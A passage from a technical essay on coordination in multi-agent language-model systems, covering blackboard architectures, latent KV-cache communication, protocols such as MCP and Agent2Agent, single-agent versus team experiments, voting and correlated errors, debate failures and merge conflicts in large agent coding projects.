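Knowledge sources responded to what others wrote down instead of calling one another. For example, the syllable program set off the program for words by writing down a syllable. Information could move both up and down the levels. One knowledge source used a partial phrase to predict which words could come before or after it, and another compared those predictions with the recorded sound.

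The main difficulty was the number of possible actions, because every ambiguous stretch of sound allowed several hypotheses and each triggered further programs. The scheduler kept this manageable by running only the most promising actions, but its priorities were estimates. As Erman and colleagues point out, nobody can be certain how useful an action is until the correct interpretation is found.

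### Blackboards for language models

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) uses a blackboard to find data in a large collection of files. Earlier systems gave a single agent all the candidate files in its context. Here, a central agent posts a request for the information it needs, and the other agents decide whether to respond. This resembles the contract net, since both begin with an announcement, but no manager compares bids and awards the task. The central agent doesn't have to know which agent has the relevant expertise, but there is no guarantee that a suitable agent will respond.

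*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) also replaces the scheduler with a language model, which selects the agents that act next. Each selected agent reads the entire blackboard, including everything from earlier rounds, and adds its output. If five agents each write 500 tokens per round, the blackboard contains 2,500 tokens after one round and 7,500 after three. By the end of the fourth round, the agents have written a total of 10,000 tokens and read 75,000.

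Hearsay-II avoided most of this reading because its monitor gave each condition program pointers to the relevant changes. The monitor could do this because every entry had a level, a time and a label from a fixed set. Kim and colleagues argue that classical blackboards are of limited use to language-model agents because they assume structured messages rather than ordinary language. The two systems from 2025 show that agents can share a blackboard written in ordinary language. However, an agent that receives pages of prose generally has to read all of it to find the parts that concern its work.

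A folder that all agents can open is not necessarily a blackboard. *ARIADNE* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs for coding competitions, distinguishes a blackboard from simple shared memory. On a blackboard, hypotheses, constraints and partial results build up in a structured form that all agents use for their next steps. A shared record also spreads mistakes. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) gives the example of medical consultations in which agents share patient information, suggested diagnoses and treatment plans. If one agent enters a wrong allergy, every other agent may rely on it.

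### Passing internal states instead of text

When an agent sends text, the receiving model has to process the words from the beginning, without the calculations the sender used to produce them. Several research groups have therefore tried to transfer the calculations themselves.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a series of layers, and each layer's output for a token is called the token's hidden state. Within each layer, the model also calculates a key and a value for every token. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value to use. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. *Beyond tokens* (2026) treats embeddings, hidden states and the KV cache as separate channels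 through which agents can communicate.

*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares methods for each channel. CIPHER sends a weighted average of the embeddings of every word in the vocabulary. If the sender assigns the highest probability to "tell" but some to "till", the average can preserve some of that uncertainty, whereas sending text requires choosing one word. AC transfers the hidden state of the sender's last token, and LatentMAS transfers the KV cache from every layer.

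*Agent Primitives* (2026) explains how two agents can share a KV cache. The software joins the first agent's cache, layer by layer, to the cache holding the second agent's instructions. Token numbering starts at 1 in both caches, so the software renumbers the tokens as one continuous sequence. The second agent then generates text as if it had processed the first agent's material itself. This works because a model can generate its next token from stored keys and values without the original words.

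The caches also have to be compatible. According to *KVMARK* (2026), their dimensions match when all agents have the same model architecture. But two models with the same architecture but different training can use the same positions for different purposes. *Agent Primitives* restricts its experiments to agents that run on the same model. Another method, C2C, addresses incompatibility by converting the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use.

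Caches are also far larger than text. If a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, its cache for 1,000 tokens takes up about 131 megabytes, while the text needs only a few kilobytes. *KVMARK* mentions a method that keeps only 10 to 20 per cent of the positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes sending a single layer.

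*KVMARK* also reports that transferring caches has consistently produced more accurate answers than transferring text in tests of mathematics, common sense and programming. The main disadvantage is that people can read text in a log but not a cache. If someone alters a cache on its way to the receiver, the change is hard to notice, so *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect it. Earlier work on compressing caches did not address this problem.

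### How the number of messages grows

The amount of communication also depends on which components are linked. The table below counts a message once for every agent that receives it. The examples assume three rounds of work, except in the independent topology, where each agent reports once. In the hybrid topology, they also assume four messages between workers per round.

| Topology | Links | Messages | With 5 workers | With 20 workers |
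|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker to an aggregator | n | 5 | 20 |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to each worker | rn | 15 | 60 |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | dn(n − 1) | 60 | 1,140 |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator to each worker, and some workers to each other | rn + pm | 27 | 72 |

Here n is the number of workers, r the number of rounds with the orchestrator, d the number of rounds in which all agents exchange views, p the number of rounds between workers, and m the number of messages in each round between workers. An assignment and the report on it count as one exchange. Kim and colleagues give dn for the decentralised topology because they count a message to all the other agents once. This is correct for writing messages, but n − 1 agents still have to read each one, which also uses tokens.

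Kim and colleagues also measured the overhead of each topology compared with a single agent, and found 58 per cent for independent agents, 263 per cent for decentralised teams, 285 per cent for centralised ones and 515 per cent for hybrids. Their formula, (T_team − T_single) / T_single, seems to compare the number of turns the agents take. If so, a centralised team took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and a hybrid team about six times as many. They describe the figures as numbers of messages, but a single agent sends no messages, so a percentage increase in messages could not be calculated.

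### Protocols for components from different makers

A company that builds all the components can choose any message format, but components from different companies need a common one. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect applications that run language models with outside tools and data. A program called a server lists the tools it offers, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. It can also offer documents and prepared instructions. Any application that follows the protocol can use the server. Connecting ten applications to fifty services could take 500 separate connectors without a standard, but a shared protocol reduces that to sixty because each application and each service needs only its own side of the connection.

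In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its network address and how others must prove their identity. Other agents can then send it tasks. The protocol defines the format of messages and results. It also defines the states of a task, so the sender can see whether the other agent is still working, needs more information, has finished or has failed. The agents do not have to reveal their memory, tools or reasoning to each other.

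Neither protocol specifies how to divide a task, what a worker should include in its report or which agent has the final say. A traveller's agent can send a correctly formatted request for the cheapest flight and still get the wrong one if it includes luggage in the price and the airline's agent does not. A card may also list skills that the agent lacks, just as bids in a contract net can be unreliable. Identity checks can confirm who sent a message, but not whether it is true.

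### Why messages cannot add information

Every handover can lose something, so a single agent that keeps all the information might seem bound to do better than a team. Tran and Kiela turn this into an argument based on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents pass on. The argument has five steps:

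1. A single agent has all of C, including its own earlier reasoning.
2. The agents in a team calculate M from C and nothing else. In symbols, M = g(C), where g may involve chance.
3. For anyone who already has C, M therefore reveals nothing more about Y.
4. By the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). The mutual information I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.
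5. The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error rate with M, or P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

If a question has four equally likely answers, the uncertainty about the answer is two bits. A context that settles the question provides two bits of information, while a summary that rules out two answers provides one. A receiver that has only this summary will guess correctly half the time. No summary of the context can provide more than two bits about the answer.

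The last step is simple to prove. An agent with C can write the same message, ignore everything else and apply the receiver's rule for choosing an answer, so it will be wrong exactly as often as the receiver. The best rule for using C must be at least as good as the receiver's rule.

The proof is sound, but its premises often fail in practice. The second premise fails when components have different data. For example, an airline's agent can see which seats are free, but a traveller's agent may not be able to. A message about the seats then adds information, because the airline's agent did not calculate it from anything the traveller's agent had. The same is true when workers together read more documents than fit into one context window. If engineers could give all the data to a single agent, the inequality would apply again.

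The theorem also assumes that the single agent can use everything in C. Real models overlook or confuse facts in long contexts, which Tran and Kiela represent by replacing C with a damaged version, C̃. The inequality still shows that M cannot contain more information than C, but M may contain more than C̃. A good summary of a long document could therefore help more than the document itself.

A broader problem with the last step is that it compares the best possible predictors. A model's written reasoning is also a product of its question and its training, so by the same inequality it adds no information about the answer. Yet in Tran and Kiela's own experiment, the average accuracy of a single agent rose from 0.290 to 0.427 when the reasoning limit increased from 100 to 5,000 tokens. Writing out intermediate steps helps because a real model cannot extract everything from the question at once.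 Dividing the steps among several agents might help for the same reason. Tran and Kiela write that the theorem guarantees a single agent will do at least as well as a team, but this is true only of ideal predictors, so real models have to be compared by experiment.

### Testing one agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela used questions that require several facts in sequence, drawn from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They took only questions that need four facts from MuSiQue. To answer a question such as "Which river flows through the birthplace of the architect of Chile's tallest building?", a model has to identify the building, the architect, the birthplace and the river. The prompts listed in the paper contain no documents, so the models apparently had to rely on what they had learned in training. Every worker also received the original question. The experiment therefore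 tests what happens when agents divide the reasoning but have the same data.

The researchers limited the thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning, without counting the prompt or the final answer. A single agent could use the whole budget in one call. The teams divided the same budget among their workers:

- In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and a different agent carries out each one.
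- In a subtask team, agents work in parallel on parts that the planner considers independent.
- In a role team, two agents try to solve the whole question, one collects relevant facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- In a debate team, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.
- In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge chooses one answer.

Tran and Kiela consider the sequential team the fairest comparison because it reasons in a chain, as a single agent does, but passes text between the steps. The table gives average accuracy across both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

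| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
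| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The single agent has the highest average score at budgets of 500 tokens and above. From 1,000 tokens on, it leads the sequential team by 0.03 to 0.04, but some of the other teams score almost as high. At 10,000 tokens, the role team is only 0.003 behind. The budget was a maximum, and the single agent left most of it unused. With Qwen3-30B on FRAMES, it used an average of 1,307 of the 10,000 tokens and scored 0.263, while the role team used 4,850 and scored 0.271. At high budgets, the single agent's main advantage is therefore that it uses fewer tokens.

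The teams did better at 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela explain that this is too little for any useful reasoning, but the budgets also weren't equal in practice. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget for Gemini models as a guide, not a strict limit. At a requested budget of 100, the reported thinking tokens averaged 84 on each collection for the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and ranged from 219 to 406 for the teams. Excluding this model reduces the sequential team's lead from 0.074 to 0.037. With the two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1, the limit was exact and the lead was only 0.021.

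Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's reported thinking token counts were unreliable. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the reported count for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent was 1,687, but its visible reasoning came to about 359 tokens. The length of the visible reasoning hardly changed between budgets of 1,000 and 10,000. A sequential team, which made several calls, produced more visible reasoning than a single agent with the same requested budget. The researchers could control only the requested budget, so they used it to compare the systems. Their results for the open models are therefore better evidence than the Gemini results of how the systems compare when they do equal amounts of reasoning.

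Tran and Kiela also tested a single agent instructed to consider several interpretations before answering. This mainly helped the Gemini models, which otherwise seemed to stop reasoning early.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced the clearest exceptions at higher budgets. On MuSiQue, the debate team beat the ordinary single agent at every budget. At 10,000 tokens it scored 0.458, against 0.428 for the ordinary agent and 0.436 for the one with extra instructions. Tran and Kiela state that the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it at every budget above 100 tokens, but their 95 per cent confidence interval for debate at 10,000 tokens, 0.461 to 0.477, does not overlap with the interval for either single agent. That interval also excludes debate's own score, so the intervals are only a rough guide. The debate team reported more than four times as many thinking tokens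 as the ordinary agent, and the additional reasoning may explain its lead.

The result for sequential teams was the same with newer models. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.491 on MuSiQue as a single agent and 0.489 as a sequential team.

The errors give some idea of how much information was lost in the messages themselves. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the team's 124 failures, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, the team never wrote down the correct answer, although it may have lost an earlier fact that it needed. The single agent also dropped a correct answer that appeared in its reasoning in 9 of its 72 failures, so information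 can be lost even when it isn't passed between agents.

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction that teams become more competitive when an agent cannot use its context properly. They used Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. According to the appendix, they let the model reason, damaged the text of its reasoning and then had it answer. Because they damaged the model's own reasoning, the test is only indirect evidence of how models handle long documents.

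| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| 70 per cent deleted | 0.229 | 0.215 |
| 70 per cent masked | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| 70 per cent replaced with random tokens | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 0.256 | 0.233 |

The team outperformed the single agent when the researchers masked or replaced most of the text, but not when they deleted it or added irrelevant sentences. With random replacements, the single agent's score fell by 0.060 and the team's by only 0.004. Tran and Kiela suggest that a sequence of steps helps filter out misleading material. The messages may also have protected the team, because the procedure damaged each agent's reasoning but not the results it passed on. Every new step therefore began with the original question and undamaged earlier results.

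## How conflicts between components are settled

Components can conflict in three main ways even when they exchange information. They may give different answers to the same question, as when one worker dates the start of a chip shortage to 2020 and another to 2021. They may make incompatible changes to shared work, as when two programming agents rewrite the same function. They may also rely on conflicting assumptions. For example, a perception module might measure the distance to a pedestrian from the camera, while the planning module treats it as the distance from the front bumper.

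Some of these conflicts are easier to notice than others. Anyone who compares the two dates can see that they differ, and software can detect that two agents changed the same line of a file. Neither module's output shows the mismatch in the distances, so it may go unnoticed until the vehicle stops too late.

### Voting

An aggregation rule turns the outputs of several components into one. For conflicting answers, the simplest rule is a majority vote, and the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century why it can work. Suppose five components answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right when at least three components are right:

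| Components that are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 0.309 |
| Four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 0.360 |
| Five | 0.7⁵ | 0.168 |

The total is 0.837, so the vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time. With fifteen components it would be right 95 per cent of the time, and adding more would bring it closer to 100. The effect reverses if each component is right less than half the time. Five components that are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority in only 32 per cent of cases.

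*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this effect to make business software reliable. The system splits a task into small steps, runs each step on several language models and takes a vote. Patel and colleagues calculate that five agents with an error rate of 5 per cent each will produce a wrong majority in only 0.11 per cent of cases, assuming their errors are independent. They justify this assumption by giving each agent a different random seed, the number that determines which of the likely words a model picks.

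### Correlated errors

Running copies of a model with different random seeds can change the words they produce, but not what the model learned in training. Suppose the model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly. If each copy independently has a 70 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, a majority vote among five copies is right 83.7 per cent of the time. But if the model always gets the same 30 per cent of questions wrong, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many copies are used. Real models fall between these extremes.

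Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose n components each produce an estimate with variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent components that would do the same work:

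m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten components with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.98, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2.

The formula applies to averages, whereas the accuracy of a vote also depends on how the errors coincide. Suppose five components, each right 70 per cent of the time, give the same answer on a randomly chosen half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.5. The vote is right 70 per cent of the time on the first half and 83.7 per cent on the second, or 76.8 per cent overall. Its gain over a single component is about half what it would be if the components always answered independently.

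Correlation between errors matters even more when a system needs to be very reliable. If their errors followed the same pattern, the five agents in Patel and colleagues' example would be wrong in about 2.6 per cent of cases, more than twenty times as often as with independent errors.

### The effective size of a team

In 1913, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements showing that people working in larger groups each contributed less. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar effect in teams of language-model agents.

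They start from the formula for m and let the correlation change with the number of agents N, so that ρ = cN^(−β). The effective size of the team is then

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

The parameter c sets the strength of the correlation, and β determines how fast it falls as the team grows. There are three cases:

- If β = 0, the correlation is the same at every size, and the effective size levels off at 1/c.
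- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, which first answered alone and then revised their answers twice. In debates, each agent saw the other agents' previous answers before revising. In two comparison conditions, agents saw either only their own previous answer ("self-correction") or answers to unrelated questions ("noise").

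The researchers calculated the effective size mainly from how varied the final answers were. It is two if 30 agents split evenly between two answers, and one if they all agree. The table gives the results for debates among copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then for debates among equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents.

| Test | One model: c | Limit 1/c | Three models: c | Limit 1/c |
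|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (724 multiple-choice questions) | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard (1,017 number problems) | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

In all these cases β was close to zero, so the thirtieth agent added almost nothing to the variety of answers. Using three different models raised the limit by about 45 per cent on GPQA Diamond and by about 60 per cent on the other two tests. Because β stayed near zero, the results show only a higher limit for mixed teams, although the paper's abstract claims that they escape the hard limit.

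Most of the agreement on MMLU-Hard existed before the agents exchanged any messages, with their first answers scoring about 0.97 for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. On GSM-Hard, where an agent can answer with any number, agreement rose from 0.51 before the debate to 0.78 afterwards.

An effective size near one is not always a fault, because it also occurs when all the agents give the correct answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 87.2 per cent of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly on its own, and a team of five copies had an effective size of 1.02 after debating. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions. On GSM-Hard, thirty self-correcting agents had an effective size of about six when measured by the variety of their answers, against 1.8 for debating agents, but when measured by correctness, both kinds of team reached a hard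 limit. Much of the extra variety seems to have consisted of different wrong answers.

The best evidence for the law comes from predictions. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated c and β from teams of two, three and five agents and predicted the results for teams of seven to thirty. The average error was 5.5 per cent for Qwen, 5.8 for Ministral and 11.9 for Llama. A simpler law with a constant correlation did almost as well, with errors of 6.6 per cent for Ministral and 14.1 for Llama, so the second parameter adds little in most cases. It helps mainly when the correlation falls as teams grow, as it did without debate on GSM-Hard. The law also fits all 44 configurations closely, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers fitted N_eff/N, and curves that level off all have much the same shape once divided by N.

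### Votes on connected questions

When components judge several questions whose answers depend on one another, the majority answers can contradict each other even if every component is consistent. Suppose three components in a vehicle judge whether an object is a pedestrian and whether it is in the vehicle's path. Under a simplified rule, the vehicle should brake if both are true.

| | Pedestrian? | In the path? | Brake? |
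|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Component 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Component 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the components accepts that a pedestrian is in the path, yet a majority also rejects braking. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no rule can always give complete and consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, gives all voters equal weight, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. Changing the size of the required majority therefore does not remove the problem in general.

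A designer therefore has to give up one of these conditions. With premise-based voting, the components vote on "pedestrian" and "in the path", and the software uses the results to decide, in this case to brake. If the components instead vote only on whether to brake, which is called conclusion-based voting, the vehicle drives on.

The two methods make different mistakes. The table shows how often the vehicle would brake if each component were right 70 per cent of the time on each premise and all the errors were independent. The last column covers a third rule, under which the vehicle brakes if at least one component decides it should.

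| Situation | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | One component is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the path | 61.5% | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Pedestrian beside the path | 16.9% | 11.4% | 50.7% |
| Other object beside the path | 4.7% | 2.3% | 24.6% |

Premise-based voting finds more of the pedestrians in danger, because a component that misjudges one premise can still vote correctly on the other. Conclusion-based voting causes fewer unnecessary stops. Hitting a pedestrian is much worse than stopping unnecessarily, so a designer might choose the third rule, but a vehicle that brakes for half the pedestrians on the pavement creates other dangers. The choice depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes as well as on accuracy.

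Another option is an arbiter, a component that examines the conflicting judgments and decides. If components 2 and 3 disagree about different premises, an arbiter, unlike a vote, can check the camera image for one premise and the distance measurement for the other. However, an arbiter that receives only the three votes has no more information than a voting rule. Also, no other component corrects the arbiter's mistakes.

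### Debate

A majority vote does not account for the reasons behind each answer. Suppose three agents check whether a patient can safely take a new drug. Two answer yes, and the third answers no because the patient's record lists another medicine that reacts badly with the drug. A majority vote would approve the drug. If the agents first read one another's explanations, the other two may change their answers.

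In debate, each agent usually answers alone first, then reads the other agents' answers and explanations and revises its own answer. The agents repeat the reading and revising until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.

Agents risk adopting an answer because it is popular. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this with a probability α that an agent in the minority adopts the majority answer after seeing one peer that holds it. If the agent sees k such peers in each of τ rounds, the chance that it keeps its own answer is (1 − α)^(kτ). With α = 0.1, four peers and three rounds, this is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. Twelve peers and one round give the same result, since only the product kτ matters. The model assumes that the majority answer stays the same and that agents that hold it never switch. When the researchers tested different combinations with the same product, the levels of agreement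 were mostly close, but they differed by up to 0.13 when some teams had only one round of revision.

Debate can still improve accuracy, but the improvement seems to have come from answering again and taking a vote, not from the other agents' arguments. On GSM-Hard, a single Qwen agent solved about 10 per cent of the problems. Debating teams gained 16.4 percentage points, while self-correcting teams, which exchanged no messages, gained 18.2. Agents that saw only irrelevant text kept about the same variety of answers as self-correcting agents. On all three tests, debating and self-correcting teams had equivalent accuracy, within five points. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

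### Why debates fail

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined what goes wrong in individual debates. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight collections, with subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and programming. The agents used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most were small, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and the largest had 120 billion. Teams usually had three, five or seven agents and at most five rounds of debate. If the agents did not agree, a moderator chose the final answer from their answers and explanations.

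The researchers selected the 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer after more than one round. A language model labelled the errors in each, and people checked its labels on a sample of 200. For comparison, the researchers labelled 500 debates that ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
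| Misuse of evidence or tools | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Premature consensus means agents agree before checking the answer. Persistent wrong framing means they keep misunderstanding the question even after a correction. For example, a team might calculate a company's profit when the question asks for its revenue, and the others might keep discussing profit after one agent points out the mistake.

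Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful and failed debates differ mainly in whether agents recover from mistakes, not in whether they make them. The equal rates of faulty reasoning support this, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The language model that labelled the debates was told when a debate had failed, but not when one had succeeded. A labeller told that the answer is wrong will look harder for the moment when agents should have corrected it. The definitions of some categories of failed recovery also depend on the final answer. The gap of 8 to 60 per cent for wrong framing is probably too large to result from the labelling alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

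The majority after the first round usually prevailed. On the six collections without programming tasks, about 61 per cent of debates began with a wrong majority, and about a third of those ended with a correct one. About nine in ten of the debates that began with a correct majority kept it. Agents in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8 per cent of all debates and failed to do so in 13.5 per cent.

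These figures also show that the share of debates with the correct answer rose from about 39 per cent after the first round to 56 per cent at the end, an improvement that Pitre and colleagues hardly discuss. On the ethics questions, however, it fell from 70.5 to 61.5 per cent. Pitre and colleagues did not compare the debating agents with agents that simply answered again, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's results suggest that such agents might have improved as much.

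Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often ignored a correct minority or failed to recover after an agent said it did not know. A supervisor that guided the discussion reduced switching back and forth between answers, but not the number of failures. Giving agents roles such as "skeptic" or "verifier" had no detectable effect.

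Access to evidence made much more difference. On two collections of questions that require several facts, retrieving relevant documents for the agents reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Without such documents, agents in a debate can combine only the facts they already have.

Self-reported confidence is a poor way to break a tie, because agents became more confident during debates even when they were wrong. Pitre and colleagues recommend checking the evidence for minority answers before accepting a consensus, but they did not test whether this would reduce failures. Stronger models may handle corrections better than the mostly small ones in this study.

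### Changes to shared files

Conflicting answers can be kept side by side until someone chooses between them, but a conflict over a shared file can destroy work. For example, two agents might open the same program. The first repairs a calculation and saves the file. The second, still working from the old version, changes a heading and saves its copy. This overwrites the repair, although neither agent made a mistake in its own task.

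The usual protections come from databases and software development:

- A lock gives one agent the exclusive right to change a file. Other agents have to wait until it releases the lock.
- Optimistic concurrency control lets every agent read the file freely. When an agent saves a change, the software checks whether the file has changed since the agent read it. If so, the save fails and the agent has to start from the new version.
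- Version merging gives every agent its own copy. The program Git compares each copy with their common starting point and combines the changes automatically. If two agents changed the same lines in different ways, it reports a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve.

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried all three in a project to build a web browser with hundreds of agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first version that gave all agents equal status. They chose tasks from a shared file and used a lock to stop two agents from taking the same one. But agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

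Optimistic concurrency control worked better and prevented collisions, but nobody was responsible for the browser as a whole. As a result, agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts.

Cursor then separated planning from execution. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which a planner divides the project into tasks and can create further planners for large parts of it. Workers carry out the tasks in their own copies of the program and do not communicate with one another. Each worker tells its planner what it changed and what problems it found. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week.

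Cursor also dropped two strict forms of coordination because they delayed the project. It first used an agent called an integrator to check and combine the workers' output, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring the program to be free of errors after every change, because one small mistake could halt the project while many agents tried to repair it at once and overwrote one another's repairs. Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors instead and recommends a final round of repairs before release.

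Lin wrote that the workers combined their changes with "minimal conflicts", but a later test by Cursor suggests otherwise. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the company had the old system and a new one rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. In one pair of runs, the old system saved 68,000 changes in two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, including 7,771 among 1,173 agents over a single file. The new system saved about one-seventieth as many changes and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts.

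In Cursor's new system, a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, so neither side judges its own work. Workers also report files that have grown too large, and another agent splits them up so that fewer workers need the same file. After four hours, the new system had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, depending on the configuration, and the old one between 11 and 77 per cent. All configurations of the new system later reached 100 per cent. These are Cursor's own results. The company changed many things at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of each change.

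Anthropic ran a smaller project of this kind in February 2026. Sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reports that they coordinated their changes in a shared repository. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. A compiler has a clear test of success, so if two agents disagree about how it should translate an instruction, running the translated program can show which is right.

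Version merging is less suitable for ordinary prose than for code. Changes to code usually affect a few lines, but an agent editing a report may shorten or reorganise several pages. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* reports that the company used Git for a knowledge base that many agents edited, and that this discarded more finished work than anything else it tried.

### Assumptions that do not fit together

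A successful merge shows only that the changes can be combined as text. If one agent changes a function to return metres instead of feet and another writes new code that expects feet, Git can merge both changes without reporting a conflict. The mismatch goes unnoticed because neither agent stated which unit it assumed.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, June 2025) makes this the main argument against dividing work among agents. Yan works at Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin. In his example, an orchestrator has to produce a copy of Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker builds the background and another builds the bird. The first misunderstands its task and makes a background that looks like a different game, Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine the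 mismatched parts.

Yan argues that giving both workers the original request would prevent only some misunderstandings, because the request may come from a long conversation and the orchestrator may have learned important details from its tools. He therefore recommends sharing the full history of the work. But workers with the same history still cannot see what each other is doing, so they may draw the bird and the background in different styles even if both understand the game correctly. Yan concludes that every action contains implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results.

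Yan's alternative was one agent that does all the work in sequence, with another model to summarise the agent's history when it becomes too long. This keeps decisions consistent but gives up working in parallel. Yan saw a use for subagents that only answer well-defined questions, because the details of their searches do not have to stay in the main agent's history. He argued that they lack the context to do anything more. He thought agents could not yet discuss their differences reliably enough to resolve them.

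Ten months later, Yan (2026) revised this position in *Multi-Agents*. He still advises against letting several agents write in parallel without close coordination, but he reports that Cognition now successfully uses systems in which one agent makes the changes and others advise or criticise. In one, a review agent checks the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two errors in each set of changes, about 58 per cent of them serious. Cognition sells both agents and does not say how many of the reported errors were false alarms.

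The review worked best when the reviewer did not see the programming agent's history, which seems to contradict Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Two agents that build parts of one product need the same assumptions so that the parts fit, but a reviewer is more independent with a fresh context, as with Claude Code. If a user asks for something insecure, the programming agent may follow the instruction, while a reviewer who sees only the code can question it. The programming agent then uses its knowledge of what the user wants to decide which criticisms apply.

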